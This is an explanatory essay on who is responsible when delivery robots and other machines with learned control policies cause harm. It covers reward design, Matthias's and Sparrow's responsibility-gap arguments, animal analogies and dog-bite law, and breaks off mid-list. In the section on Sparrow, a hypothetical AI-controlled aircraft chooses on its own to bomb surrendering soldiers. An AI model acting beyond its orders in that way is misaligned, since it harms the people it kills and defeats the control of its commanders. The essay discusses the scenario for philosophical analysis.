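# Who is responsible when a machine with a learned control policy causes harm

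## Learned control policies and the kinds of responsibility

A learned control policy is a rule, produced by training rather than written by a programmer, that maps what a machine senses to what it does. Such policies control many delivery robots, self-driving cars and drones. When one of these machines hurts somebody, it may have moved in a way that nobody programmed, ordered or foresaw, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about who is then responsible. Some argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for certain harms of this kind, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias named this a responsibility gap in 2004. Others reply that existing rules for animals, employees and other delegates already cover the case, that people are responsible for deciding to use the machine, or that a gap would do little harm.

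The pavement delivery robot is a useful example because it is common, slow and easy to describe. The City of Boston compares the popular models to little coolers on wheels, which either drive themselves or take commands from a remote operator who sees through their cameras. Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* reports that one maker, Starship, has a fleet of 2,700 robots, which together cross roads 100,000 times a day.

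KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Trudy Perez. Perez, a parking attendant who was 73 at the time, alleges that a Starship robot crossed in front of her, then reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down, fracturing her spine. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light in October 2026. A bus driver braked sharply to avoid it, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured. Neither report establishes whether a learned policy, a written rule or a remote operator produced the robot's movement.

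The following case is invented so that the relevant facts can be fixed. A developer trains a control policy for a delivery robot by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, and sells the robots to an operating company. That company, the deployer, decided to use the robots, chose the streets and set the staffing. Its remote supervisor watches twelve robots on video and can stop any of them with a button. One lunchtime, a parked van blocks most of a pavement. The robot cuts behind the van at full speed, without waiting, and hits a pedestrian coming round the other side, who falls and breaks her wrist. The supervisor is looking at the feed from another robot, which is stuck on a kerb. No sensor has failed, and nobody at either company has seen a robot make that move before.

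According to SupplyChainBrain's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the operator Serve Robotics had one supervisor for every four robots on the street and hoped to reach one for hundreds. The robots in Jersey City weigh up to 55 pounds and travel at up to five miles per hour. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center photographed one that had stopped where an illegally parked vehicle blocked its crossing.

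### How training produces a policy

Engineers once wrote a delivery robot's behaviour as explicit rules, such as "stop if an obstacle is closer than a set distance". *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) describes a move beyond purely rule-based control towards methods that rely on data. In *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog*, Golemo, Moniz and colleagues (2026) explain in detail how they trained the policy for a related machine, a four-legged robot they built to lead blind people along pavements and corridors.

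The policy's input, called the observation, is an overhead picture of the surroundings, 200 pixels on each side, which software assembles from camera and laser readings. It shows the path, walls, obstacles, pedestrians and the blind handler. The policy also receives the two previous pictures, so that movement is visible. The output, called the action, is three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. A neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable constants called weights, computes the action from the observation. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the machine moves arbitrarily.

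Next the engineers write a reward, a formula that scores each step the robot takes in a simulator. In Milo's case a step in collision with a wall costs 4.0 points, with a pedestrian 3.0 and with an obstacle 2.0. Forward motion earns points according to

2.0 × exp(−(v − 0.9)² / 0.3²),

where v is forward speed in metres per second. A speed of 0.9 therefore earns the full 2.0 points, 0.6 earns about 0.74, and standing still earns almost nothing. Smaller terms discourage swerving and sudden changes of motion, and two more depend on how clear the space around robot and handler is.

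Training then proceeds by trial and error. In each round, ten simulated pavements run side by side for 64 steps, and the training program compares each action's result with a running estimate of the usual result from that point. It adjusts the weights to make actions that did better than the estimate more likely and those that did worse less likely, with a cap on each adjustment. Golemo and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds, or about 1.28 million simulated steps, in roughly ten minutes. Over those rounds, the total reward across many steps rises, with later steps counting for slightly less.

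Suppose the invented developer used the same point values. Standing still behind the van for ten steps would lose about 20 points of speed reward, while each step in contact with a pedestrian would lose 3 points. Training on such a score can favour squeezing through gaps if the simulated pedestrians seldom stand on the far side. This could happen without anyone at the developer intending or noticing it. The developer's files would contain a simulator, a reward formula, an update procedure and a long table of numbers, but no instruction about vans. Other rewards have even less to do with particular manoeuvres. In the simulation of *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (2025), the robot received heavy penalties for collisions and for leaving a 15-metre-long pavement, and a large reward for reaching the far end.

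People still shape the result, sometimes directly. Golemo and colleagues chose the radius of Milo's safety zones by trying different values. Smaller zones gave "more aggressive and dangerous policies", and larger ones made the robots skittish. They also set the point values by what succeeded in simulation, so the 3.0 for hitting a pedestrian is not an estimate of how bad that is. Between the policy and the motors, they put a hand-written filter that slows the robot as it nears an obstacle. Even so, Milo sometimes side-stepped when a pedestrian overtook it from behind, a behaviour that no one had specified.

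That policy was frozen after training in the simulator and ran unchanged on the real robot. A policy may instead keep learning in use. At the extreme, software on the robot adjusts the weights as it drives, so the robot may react differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday. In a middle arrangement, developers train the policy further on data collected while the robot operates. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a person watch a delivery robot over a remote link and take over when its planned path looked unsafe or inconsiderate. Each takeover supplied a pair of paths, the person's and the one it replaced, and training on these pairs made paths like the person's more likely. Starship also uses data from about 200 million road crossings to keep training its models, according to Estonia.ee.

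Whether a policy is frozen or keeps learning after deployment matters for tracing a harm to its causes. The hypothetical robot runs a frozen policy, so the developer tested the same policy that was controlling the robot when it hit the pedestrian, even if the tests missed that situation. If the robot had kept learning on the streets where the company operates it, it would have hit her under a policy that nobody had tested in that form, and its experience on those streets and the supervisor's corrections would have helped shape that policy.

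### Senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things when asked about the broken wrist, and much disagreement comes from people answering different questions. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes some of these meanings with the example of a scientist carrying a tube of poison. If a fly in her eye makes her stumble and the tube breaks, she has caused her colleagues' deaths but is not morally responsible for them. If she drops the tube because she wants them dead, she is also morally responsible. She has a duty to check the tube for cracks whether or not it breaks.

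Causal responsibility is the easiest of these to establish. The developer, the operating company, the supervisor, the robot and whoever parked the van are all causally responsible for the pedestrian's injury. Investigators can use these causes to decide where to look, but they don't establish who was at fault.

Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of resentment, censure or punishment because of a fault. The supervisor would be blameworthy if she had been watching a film, but she was attending to another robot, which was her job. There may have been no fault at all, and any fault must lie elsewhere, perhaps in assigning twelve robots to one supervisor or in a test programme that left out parked vans.

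Answerability means that someone can rightly be asked to explain and justify their part in a harm. They can be answerable without being to blame, because they may have a good answer. The pedestrian may want to know why the robot did not wait, why it was on that street at lunchtime and why one person had twelve machines to watch. The developer should answer the first question, and the operating company should answer the other two.

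Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Under a fault-based rule, the pedestrian must show that somebody took less care than the law requires. Perez's suit is of this kind, since she alleges that Starship failed to operate its robot safely. Under strict liability, the pedestrian need not prove intent or carelessness, and the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Some strict rules still require proof of other things, such as a defect in the product. A strict rule could make the operating company pay for the wrist injury even if everyone agreed that it had done nothing wrong. Insurance further separates payment from blame. An attorney interviewed by KYMA said that Arizona requires at least $100,000 of cover on each delivery robot, as well as a human monitor.

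Forward-looking duty concerns what people must do before or after a harm. The developer must test the robot, the operating company must staff the control room, and the supervisor must watch the robot and stop it in time. After a collision, someone must stop the machine and call for help. The Tallinn robot drove off, and the city's transport company said that leaving the scene without meeting the legal obligations of a participant in an accident may be an offence. It is less obvious who has those obligations when there is no human driver.

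### Control, knowledge and the gap

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over the act or outcome. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, the relevant facts and risks. Other lists divide these requirements differently. For example, the encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists a causal connection, an ability to consider consequences, and freedom to choose.

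On one standard reading, control is the power to have done otherwise. The supervisor could have pressed the button if she had been looking at the right feed. The developer could do nothing at that moment, but could have changed the reward or the simulated streets months earlier. Much of the dispute over responsibility gaps is about whether that earlier control is enough. In some real accidents the question hardly comes up, because a person chose the machine's path. In March, a delivery robot run by Coco Robotics hit a bus shelter. A company executive said that poor light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

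A supervisor can also have a button to press but very little control. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This suggests that putting a human in the loop may leave that human with little sense of having contributed to the outcome, though how participants felt does not settle whether they met either condition for responsibility.

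Ignorance is only sometimes an excuse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who runs a red light because she has never heard of the rule. She is still responsible, since drivers have a duty to know it. Philosophers dispute how much awareness blame requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes the requirement that a person be aware of acting wrongly, along with weaker ones, such as being able to notice what makes the act wrong. In the delivery robot case, whether people knew of the risk also depends on how specifically it is described. Everyone involved knew that delivery robots sometimes run into people, though nobody knew that this robot would cut behind this van.

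A responsibility gap exists when no one meets the conditions for responsibility, yet it seems that someone ought to bear it. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines it as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories allow us to assign and the amount that robust intuitions call for. The mismatch can be partial. For example, the supervisor might deserve a little blame, but far less than seems warranted by the injury. There is no gap when a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, because on reflection nobody thinks that someone must be responsible. There is also no gap when someone is responsible but cannot be found, such as the person who dropped the chewing gum now stuck to a shoe.

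Da Silva credits the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich with a sharper test. A responsibility gap exists when something with only minimal agency does something that no one is responsible for, but a human who did the same thing would be responsible. A human courier who cut behind the van at full speed would be responsible for the wrist injury. So if the robot counts as a minimal agent, whether there is a gap depends on whether anyone else is responsible.

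Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, use the word more widely, for four kinds of shortfall. Each has a counterpart in the invented case:

- A culpability gap: the collision was avoidable, but no individual could have predicted or prevented it, so everyone has a legitimate excuse.
- A moral accountability gap: the supervisor wants to tell the pedestrian why the robot did not wait, and cannot, because the policy is opaque to her.
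- A public accountability gap: the city that licensed the robots cannot explain to residents how they behave around parked vehicles, because the private developer keeps that to itself.
- An active responsibility gap: the developer's engineers think of their job as faster deliveries, and it does not occur to them that the safety of people on the pavement is their business too.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace these gaps to several causes, some much older than machine learning. Bureaucracies and corporations already produced culpability gaps, partly through the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of finding a responsible individual when many people each contributed a little. They propose designing systems for meaningful human control, so that a system responds to human reasons and someone who understands it can answer for what it does.

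Da Silva objects that using one label for all four can cause confusion, because fixing one may not fix another. The objection seems right, since the developer could publish a full explanation of why the robot went behind the van and the pedestrian might still have nobody to blame for her wrist injury.

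## The case that no one can fairly be held responsible

The pedestrian would have nobody to blame for her injured wrist if everyone connected with the robot lacked control over what it did. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of machines that learn can lack this control, and so cannot fairly be held responsible. Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), but his argument concerns whose decision it was, while Matthias's concerns what people can predict and control. One argument can therefore apply to a machine when the other doesn't.

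### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. People hold the operator responsible for what such a machine does while it works as its manufacturer specified, and hold the manufacturer responsible when it does not. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Candles don't come with manuals, but everyone knows roughly how they should behave. On this view, a manufacturer passes control to the operator by specifying in a manual what the machine will do in normal use, and responsibility goes with the control.

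His argument that learning machines upset this arrangement runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had suitable control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. The operating manual of an ordinary machine gives the operator this control, because it tells her what the machine will do.
3. A machine that learns while it works has no fixed set of behaviours, so the manufacturer has nothing definite to hand over.
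4. Such a machine learns by trial and error. Some errors are therefore part of how it works, and more careful engineering would not remove them.
5. Often nobody can supervise the machine well enough to catch its errors, because it is too fast, has better information than the supervisor or would cost too much to watch.
6. For some harms, then, neither the manufacturer nor the operator had suitable control, and neither is responsible.
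7. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so such harms will keep occurring.

"Control" is a broad term here. It takes in what the knowledge condition requires as well as what the control condition does.

Matthias illustrates the argument with two versions of a Mars rover. In the first, a NASA technician steers the rover from Earth. There is a sandstorm, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible for this and society bears the loss. In the second, the rover steers itself. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to judge new ground that looks similar. It also falls into a hole, but the technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly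 implemented, and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars, which was not part of the original program.

His next example is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the system should learn to leave idle elevators there, and to stop when the conference ends. One day it leaves an executive waiting on that floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will eventually approach a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

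The robot pet is the closest of Matthias's examples to the delivery robot. In 1999, Sony began selling AIBO, a robotic dog that could learn words and movements. Matthias imagines a more advanced model that keeps adjusting its walk to improve its performance, and learns to gallop because this saves battery power. It gallops around the apartment, runs into a small child and injures him. Nobody asked for the pet to charge at children or for the delivery robot to cut behind vans. In both cases, the machine became dangerous to people nearby by improving at something harmless, such as saving battery power or travelling quickly. But the pet learned to gallop in the family's home, while the delivery robot learned its manoeuvre in the developer's simulator.

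### From coder to creator

Matthias also describes how newer techniques have gradually reduced the programmer's control. A traditional programmer, whom he calls a coder, writes every statement of the program. She can inspect it at any moment, and any error in it is hers, which she can find and fix. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, she no longer decides the order in which the steps run, but she can still read and correct the rules. With a neural network, she has only weights to inspect, so she can find out what it has learned only by testing it.

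With reinforcement learning, as he describes it, the network keeps changing while it works, so the programmer's test results go out of date. With genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the final program, so she does not write it herself. If the machine also moves around on its own, it may go wrong where she cannot see it. By this stage she is what he calls a "creator of software organisms". Part of the control she has lost passes to the environment, meaning the people and situations that the machine learns from.

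More recent writers apply the same reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces responsibility gaps to users, developers, deployers and third parties all lacking complete control of an agent. This is a much weaker condition than the argument needs, because nobody has complete control of a car on an icy road, yet drivers are still responsible for much of what happens there. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a harder case, in which the owner has died and the agent is still running with no operator. It also mentions owners who hide behind shell companies, but they are responsible people who are hard to find, and Da Silva does not count that as a gap.

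### How much Matthias's argument shows

Matthias says in his first footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. This makes his conclusion look broader than it is, since a strict liability rule can make a company pay for harms it could not control. He partly recognises this when he says that taxes and insurance spread the cost of accidents such as the loss of the rover. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) later proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility, which suggests he came to see the need to separate legal from moral responsibility.

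The argument has a similar problem with answerability. The 2004 paper describes a responsible person as someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or whom others may rightly resent or praise. The delivery robot's engineers can fit the first description even if it would be unfair to resent them. So the argument mainly supports the claim that no one can fairly be blamed.

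Another footnote weakens even that conclusion. Matthias concedes that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual did not properly warn of their dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. But it matters a great deal to someone looking for a responsible person. Suppose the developer knew that its robots sometimes fail to slow down at blind gaps. It is responsible if it sold them without a warning, and if it did warn the operating company, that company took on the risk by sending the robots down streets full of parked vans.

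Matthias reasonably replies that a warning must be fairly specific to give anyone control. If the operating company is told only that "This robot may do things that we cannot foresee", it can act on the warning only by leaving the robots in the depot. Whether that option is enough to make the company responsible is a separate dispute.

The hand-steered rover raises a different difficulty. It learned nothing, and Matthias finds it unremarkable that nobody was responsible for its loss, so he needs a reason to call the loss of the learning rover a responsibility gap and not just another accident. He points out that harms from learning machines are a growing class, but they could still be accidents however many there are. A better answer is that these machines do work that people used to do. A human courier would have been responsible for the same move, and replacing the courier with a robot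 removes that responsible person, which a storm or a hidden hole does not do.

Matthias's claim that society cannot do without these machines also depends on the machine. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers made it lean towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse. It is meant for places with no experienced pathologist, so requiring an expert to check each result would defeat its purpose. The delivery robot carries lunch, which a person on a bicycle could carry, and it is slow enough for a supervisor to watch and stop. Matthias allows that supervision may be impossible "for economic reasons", but the invented company could have hired more supervisors and decided not to, which is a weak basis for saying that it lacked control.

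Matthias's argument does not require the robot to be intelligent or to have intentions, and he says that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. The argument does require that neither the developer nor the operating company could know the robot's behaviour in advance, and that supervision be impossible. His main reason for expecting such ignorance is that the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, but the invented robot's policy is frozen. It made its trial-and-error mistakes on simulated pavements, where they hurt nobody, and the developer could test the finished product for as long as it liked.

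His remaining point is that nobody can read a neural network's behaviour from its weights. If the robot's input is a picture of 40,000 pixels, like that of Milo, the robot guide dog, no manual could list what the robot will do for every such picture. This limits what the developer could have known, but more testing would have revealed more, and a parked van is an ordinary thing to test for. The argument therefore fits the robot only in part. It would fit much better if the robot had gone on learning in the street, although someone would then have chosen to let it.

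### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines that an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned or mistaken its target. It has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the attack would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

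The question matters to Sparrow because of just war theory, which concerns when and how people may fight. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, an army owes its enemies at least this much respect, and without it the army treats them "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons, and a rule of war such as the ban on attacking civilians achieves little if nobody can have broken it. Sparrow accepts that nobody will be responsible for some accidents. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

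He considers the programmers first. They are responsible if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they told the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it accepts that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

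The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, and armed forces prefer this answer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that shells can land off target, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are autonomous only in the sense of being unpredictable, but he argues that autonomy involves more than that. People expect smart weapons to be more reliable than ordinary ones, whereas if autonomy were only unpredictability, an army could trust a weapon less the more autonomous it was. He concludes that an autonomous weapon must also choose its own targets, and that its orders influence what it does without determining it. An officer who took the blame would then be taking it for a choice the machine made.

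The only remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding it responsible makes sense only if people can at least imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock the machine's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but these acts would not be punishments unless the machine suffered in a way that moved people as human suffering does. People would also have to feel that they had seriously wronged the machine if it later turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person whose destruction mattered as much as a soldier's death, so there would be little point in sending it to war to save soldiers. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard.

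Sparrow compares intelligent weapons to child soldiers. The adults who command child soldiers do not control their decisions, and the children do not understand the moral meaning of those decisions well enough to be responsible for them. Sparrow writes that when child armies kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. Unreliability is not the main problem, since a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height. He thinks intelligent weapons will enter the same middle zone, where they are independent enough that other people are not responsible for what they do, but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. An army that uses such a weapon must either leave the victims with nobody to hold responsible or unfairly blame an officer, so he concludes that using it is unethical.

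Sparrow grants that having a human approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. He doubts that this arrangement would last, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the radio link. Neither reason matters much on a pavement, where the robot can stop and wait for instructions.

### Whether the middle zone exists

Sparrow's reason for rejecting the artillery comparison is unconvincing. A gun that misses one time in a hundred is more reliable than one that misses one time in ten, but the gunner cannot predict the misses of either. A smart weapon could be more reliable than a shell and still fail unpredictably without also having a power of choice. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the machine could have chosen otherwise in some deeper sense, and Sparrow admits that this "could" remains "somewhat mysterious".

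The child soldiers give him more support, because they clearly make choices. But Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that he draws the wrong conclusion from them. They accept that the middle zone exists. Two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, and if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. Simpson and Müller deny that the same is true of killings by the children whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in Uganda and neighbouring countries, because its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for those.

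The International Criminal Court has since moved towards trying Kony. The American Society of International Law reports that judges confirmed 39 charges against him on November 6, 2025. In 29 of them, he is accused of committing crimes jointly with others and through other people, or else of ordering or inducing those crimes, which include murder and using children under 15 in the fighting. He has not been convicted, and the trial cannot begin without him. Still, the court is treating his use of children as a crime, and it would be strange if using them also excused him from responsibility for what the children did.

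Kony wanted massacres, but an officer who launches a robot may not. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing the robot to a learner driver. Driving is permissible, but letting a learner drive alone is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible if she crashes. The comparison works well if the officer should have known that the machine was not competent, but less well if the machine passed every reasonable test.

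Engineers build a bridge to an agreed standard of reliability, and if a flood expected only once in 300 years destroys it, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller concede that weapons can leave the same kind of gap in blameworthiness when they fail under conditions they were never required to withstand.

Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) that it is incoherent to suppose a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. In *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025), he argues that either the machine makes real decisions and is responsible for what it does, or it does not and the people who designed, deployed and used it are responsible. The inference from making real decisions to being responsible seems hasty, since ten-year-olds make real decisions and are not fully responsible for them.

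Robillard is more persuasive about what these machines are. He thinks an AI system's apparent decisions are really its programmers' intentions, carried out by hardware, so the system is no more an agent than any other product of many people's work. If that is right, no machine of this kind falls in the middle zone, whether or not children do. But he also accepts that there are genuine accidents for which nobody is responsible, so his dilemma does not guarantee that the victim will have someone to blame.

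Sparrow's argument has another weak point even if the zone exists. Sparrow says in a note that it is an oversimplification to claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. Others may share some responsibility, for example because they created the circumstances in which it acted. If the officer is partly responsible for the deaths because she sent the weapon, the requirement of just war may still be met.

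Champagne and Tonkens (2013) agree with him that someone must be responsible, and suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. An officer who volunteered would have less reason to complain of unfairness. She would also become answerable, although it is doubtful that signing a document can put her at fault for a bombing she did not choose.

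In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) narrowed his own argument. He counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose targets without human oversight and is complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. He suspects that the argument about responsibility depends on a richer kind of autonomy than this. He writes that at least some of the weapons then being planned seemed likely to have no agency at all and would arguably just carry out their users' intentions.

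The delivery robot probably falls below the middle zone too. Sparrow's argument requires a machine that acts for reasons of its own, has something like beliefs and values, and can revise them in light of experience, but cannot suffer in the way punishment requires. The delivery robot meets only the last condition. Its frozen policy only turns pictures into movements, in a way shaped by the reward the developer chose. Sparrow himself holds that when something with so little autonomy causes harm, the person who put it there is responsible, if anyone is.

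In another note, however, Sparrow says that his weapon's reasons need not exist inside it in the form he gives them. They are the reasons an observer would attribute to it to make sense of its behaviour. An observer could equally say that the delivery robot went behind the van because it wanted to keep up its speed. If that were enough, the middle zone would include many machines, among them the homing missiles that Sparrow regards as ordinary weapons, so he needs a stricter test, which he does not supply.

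The requirement that someone be responsible for each death is also a rule about war, and it does not easily apply to a lunchtime collision. The pedestrian is still owed answers, but the developer and the operating company can give them. Even if a delivery robot did belong in the middle zone, a trained dog would too, and people rarely conclude that nobody is responsible when a dog bites someone.

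## The case from trained animals

Dogs keep learning from experience throughout their lives, act without waiting for orders and sometimes do things their owners never expected. Owners cannot predict a dog's next action by examining its brain. By Matthias's reasoning, owners should therefore often escape responsibility when their dogs bite. In practice, people routinely hold owners responsible, and several writers conclude that machines with learned control policies need not leave a responsibility gap either.

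Animal training can closely resemble machine training. In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, the ethicist Baker (2022) describes how the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer a bomb during the Second World War. A pigeon inside the bomb watched an image of an enemy ship on a screen and, if the image drifted from the centre, pecked at controls that corrected the steering. Skinner used operant conditioning, rewarding the behaviour he wanted so that the pigeons repeated it. The pigeons learned a mapping from pictures to steering commands that nobody had written down, which is roughly what the delivery robot has. If one of these bombs had hit a hospital ship, it is hard to imagine an inquiry finding nobody responsible because a pigeon had been steering.

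### The argument and its versions

Dog owners are a counterexample to Matthias's argument. If learning, independence and unpredictability freed people from responsibility, they would free dog owners too. They don't, so Matthias must be wrong on at least one point. Either people can be responsible without the control he requires, or owners have enough control because they can train, muzzle, fence in and leash their dogs.

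Military working dogs also pose a problem for Sparrow's argument that a weapon might be too independent for its commander to be responsible and too simple to be responsible itself. The dogs are clearly alive and conscious, as *When Robots Go To War* points out, but they have no individual responsibilities for which an army could punish them. Few people conclude from this that their handlers aren't responsible for the harm the dogs cause.

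The comparison with animals can be used to write liability rules as well as to refute the responsibility gap. In *Robots as Animals* (2009), Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed making the owner of a semi-autonomous machine liable for supervising it negligently, just as the owner of a domesticated animal is. In a 2010 follow-up paper, they and a fourth author distinguished dangerous robots from safe ones and suggested that bans or restrictions might suit the dangerous ones, as they do dangerous dogs.

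Under the 2009 rule, the operating company pays the pedestrian with the broken wrist if it was careless to give one supervisor twelve robots. If twelve was a reasonable number, she gets nothing under the rule, which is the case Matthias was worried about. The rule covers only the owner, so it doesn't address what the developer left out of its simulator.

In *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021), Baker uses comparisons with military dogs and mercenaries to argue that some of the most common ethical objections to autonomous weapons are overstated or misguided. His main example in the later book is the combat assault dog, which enters buildings ahead of special forces soldiers with a camera on its body. Its trainers teach it to attack any armed person it finds. The soldiers usually do the killing, but Baker cites an unconfirmed newspaper report that a British dog killed a gunman in Syria in 2018, after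 its handler took off its muzzle and sent it into a house from which the patrol was under fire.

The handler in that story could not see the gunman and did not choose him as the target. The dog found him, judged in its own way that he was a target, and attacked. This is close to the delegation that troubles critics of autonomous weapons, yet Baker knows of no published objection to using dogs in war other than concern for the dogs. The lack of objections is weak evidence that the practice is acceptable, since people may not have thought about it, but it does mean that Sparrow has to explain why the robot is worse.

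### How a training card divides responsibility

Britain's Ministry of Defence and its science laboratory, Dstl, created a set of training cards for teams that build AI tools. One of them, *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, applies Baker's analogy to several people at once.

According to the card, the owner or handler is accountable if a dog "goes rogue" and hurts someone. Investigators may also question the trainer, and even the breeder, to find out whether they contributed. The authorities may destroy the dog to protect the public, not to punish it.

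In the card's most useful example, a person agrees to look after a new neighbour's dog, and the neighbour leaves a note about its food and favourite toy. If the dog does something bad, the sitter is accountable despite knowing little about the dog, because the sitter is in charge. But the neighbour shares accountability if the note left out something important, such as the dog's dislike of postmen.

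In the invented case, the developer plays the roles of breeder, trainer and neighbour, because it made the robot, trained it and handed it over with whatever documents it chose to write. Its manual would be like the neighbour's note if it described battery charging in detail but left out what the robot does when something blocks the pavement. The operating company is the sitter, and under this scheme it can't excuse itself by saying that it hardly knew the machine.

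It is less clear who the handler is. The supervisor comes closest, because she watches the robot and can stop it. But she resembles a dog walker whose firm has given her twelve dogs to walk at once. If one bites someone while she is untangling another, the natural complaint is against the firm. The card makes almost no distinction between owner and handler. That is harmless when one person is both, but in a control room it could put the blame on the employee with the least say in decisions.

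The card also suggests ways to limit a machine's freedom. A walled exercise area corresponds to a fixed zone of operation, and a short lead corresponds to close supervision that the handler can relax or tighten as needed. However, a lead restrains a dog even when the handler is looking elsewhere, while a supervisor's stop button works only if she is watching the right screen. A speed limit near blind spots, built into the robot, would be a better counterpart to the lead.

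### How the law treats animals

Courts have long had to decide who pays for damage done by animals, so lawyers can offer actual rulings as well as an analogy. In 1816 a New York court refused to make a bull's owner pay for a horse it had gored, because nobody had proved that he knew the bull had a habit of causing harm. The modern rules are based on carelessness, knowledge of a dangerous tendency, and the difference between wild and domestic species.

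The first two appear in the New York Court of Appeals' *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025). Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, was handing over a package in December 2018 when a roughly 70-pound dog slipped past its owner at the front door and bit her shoulder. She needed several operations. The owner who had opened the door testified that he had never seen the dog growl or bare its teeth. Two other postal workers swore that it regularly snarled at them and slammed into the window so loudly that anyone at home would have noticed.

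Under New York's strict liability rule, an owner who knows or should know of an animal's "vicious propensities" must pay for the harm those propensities cause, however careful the owner was. The term covers any tendency to act in a way that puts others at risk, so a dog need not have bitten anyone before. Growling, snapping or baring its teeth may be enough to send the question to trial, and the judges decided that the postal workers' evidence was enough in this case.

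Flanders also claimed that the owners had been negligent. New York had barred negligence claims against animal owners since 2006, when the same court rejected one from a carpenter. A bull had charged him while he was repairing bedding in a dairy barn, and nobody had told him that it roamed loose there. In a later case, a dog dragged a metal bicycle rack into a busy city street, where the rack hit someone. A lower court reluctantly rejected the negligence claim because of the 2006 rule.

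The judges in Flanders's case dropped that rule, partly because it gave owners little incentive to find out how their animals might cause harm. An injured person in New York can now base a claim on the owner's knowledge of a dangerous tendency, the owner's carelessness, or both. The court sent both of Flanders's claims back for further proceedings without deciding whether the dog's owners were liable.

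In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* separates animals by species. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. The keeper of a tiger is liable for any damage it causes, even if he took every precaution and did not know it was dangerous. He has only a few defences, such as that the injured person was wholly at fault or had voluntarily accepted the risk.

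For other species, such as dogs and horses, the keeper is strictly liable only if the injured person proves three things:

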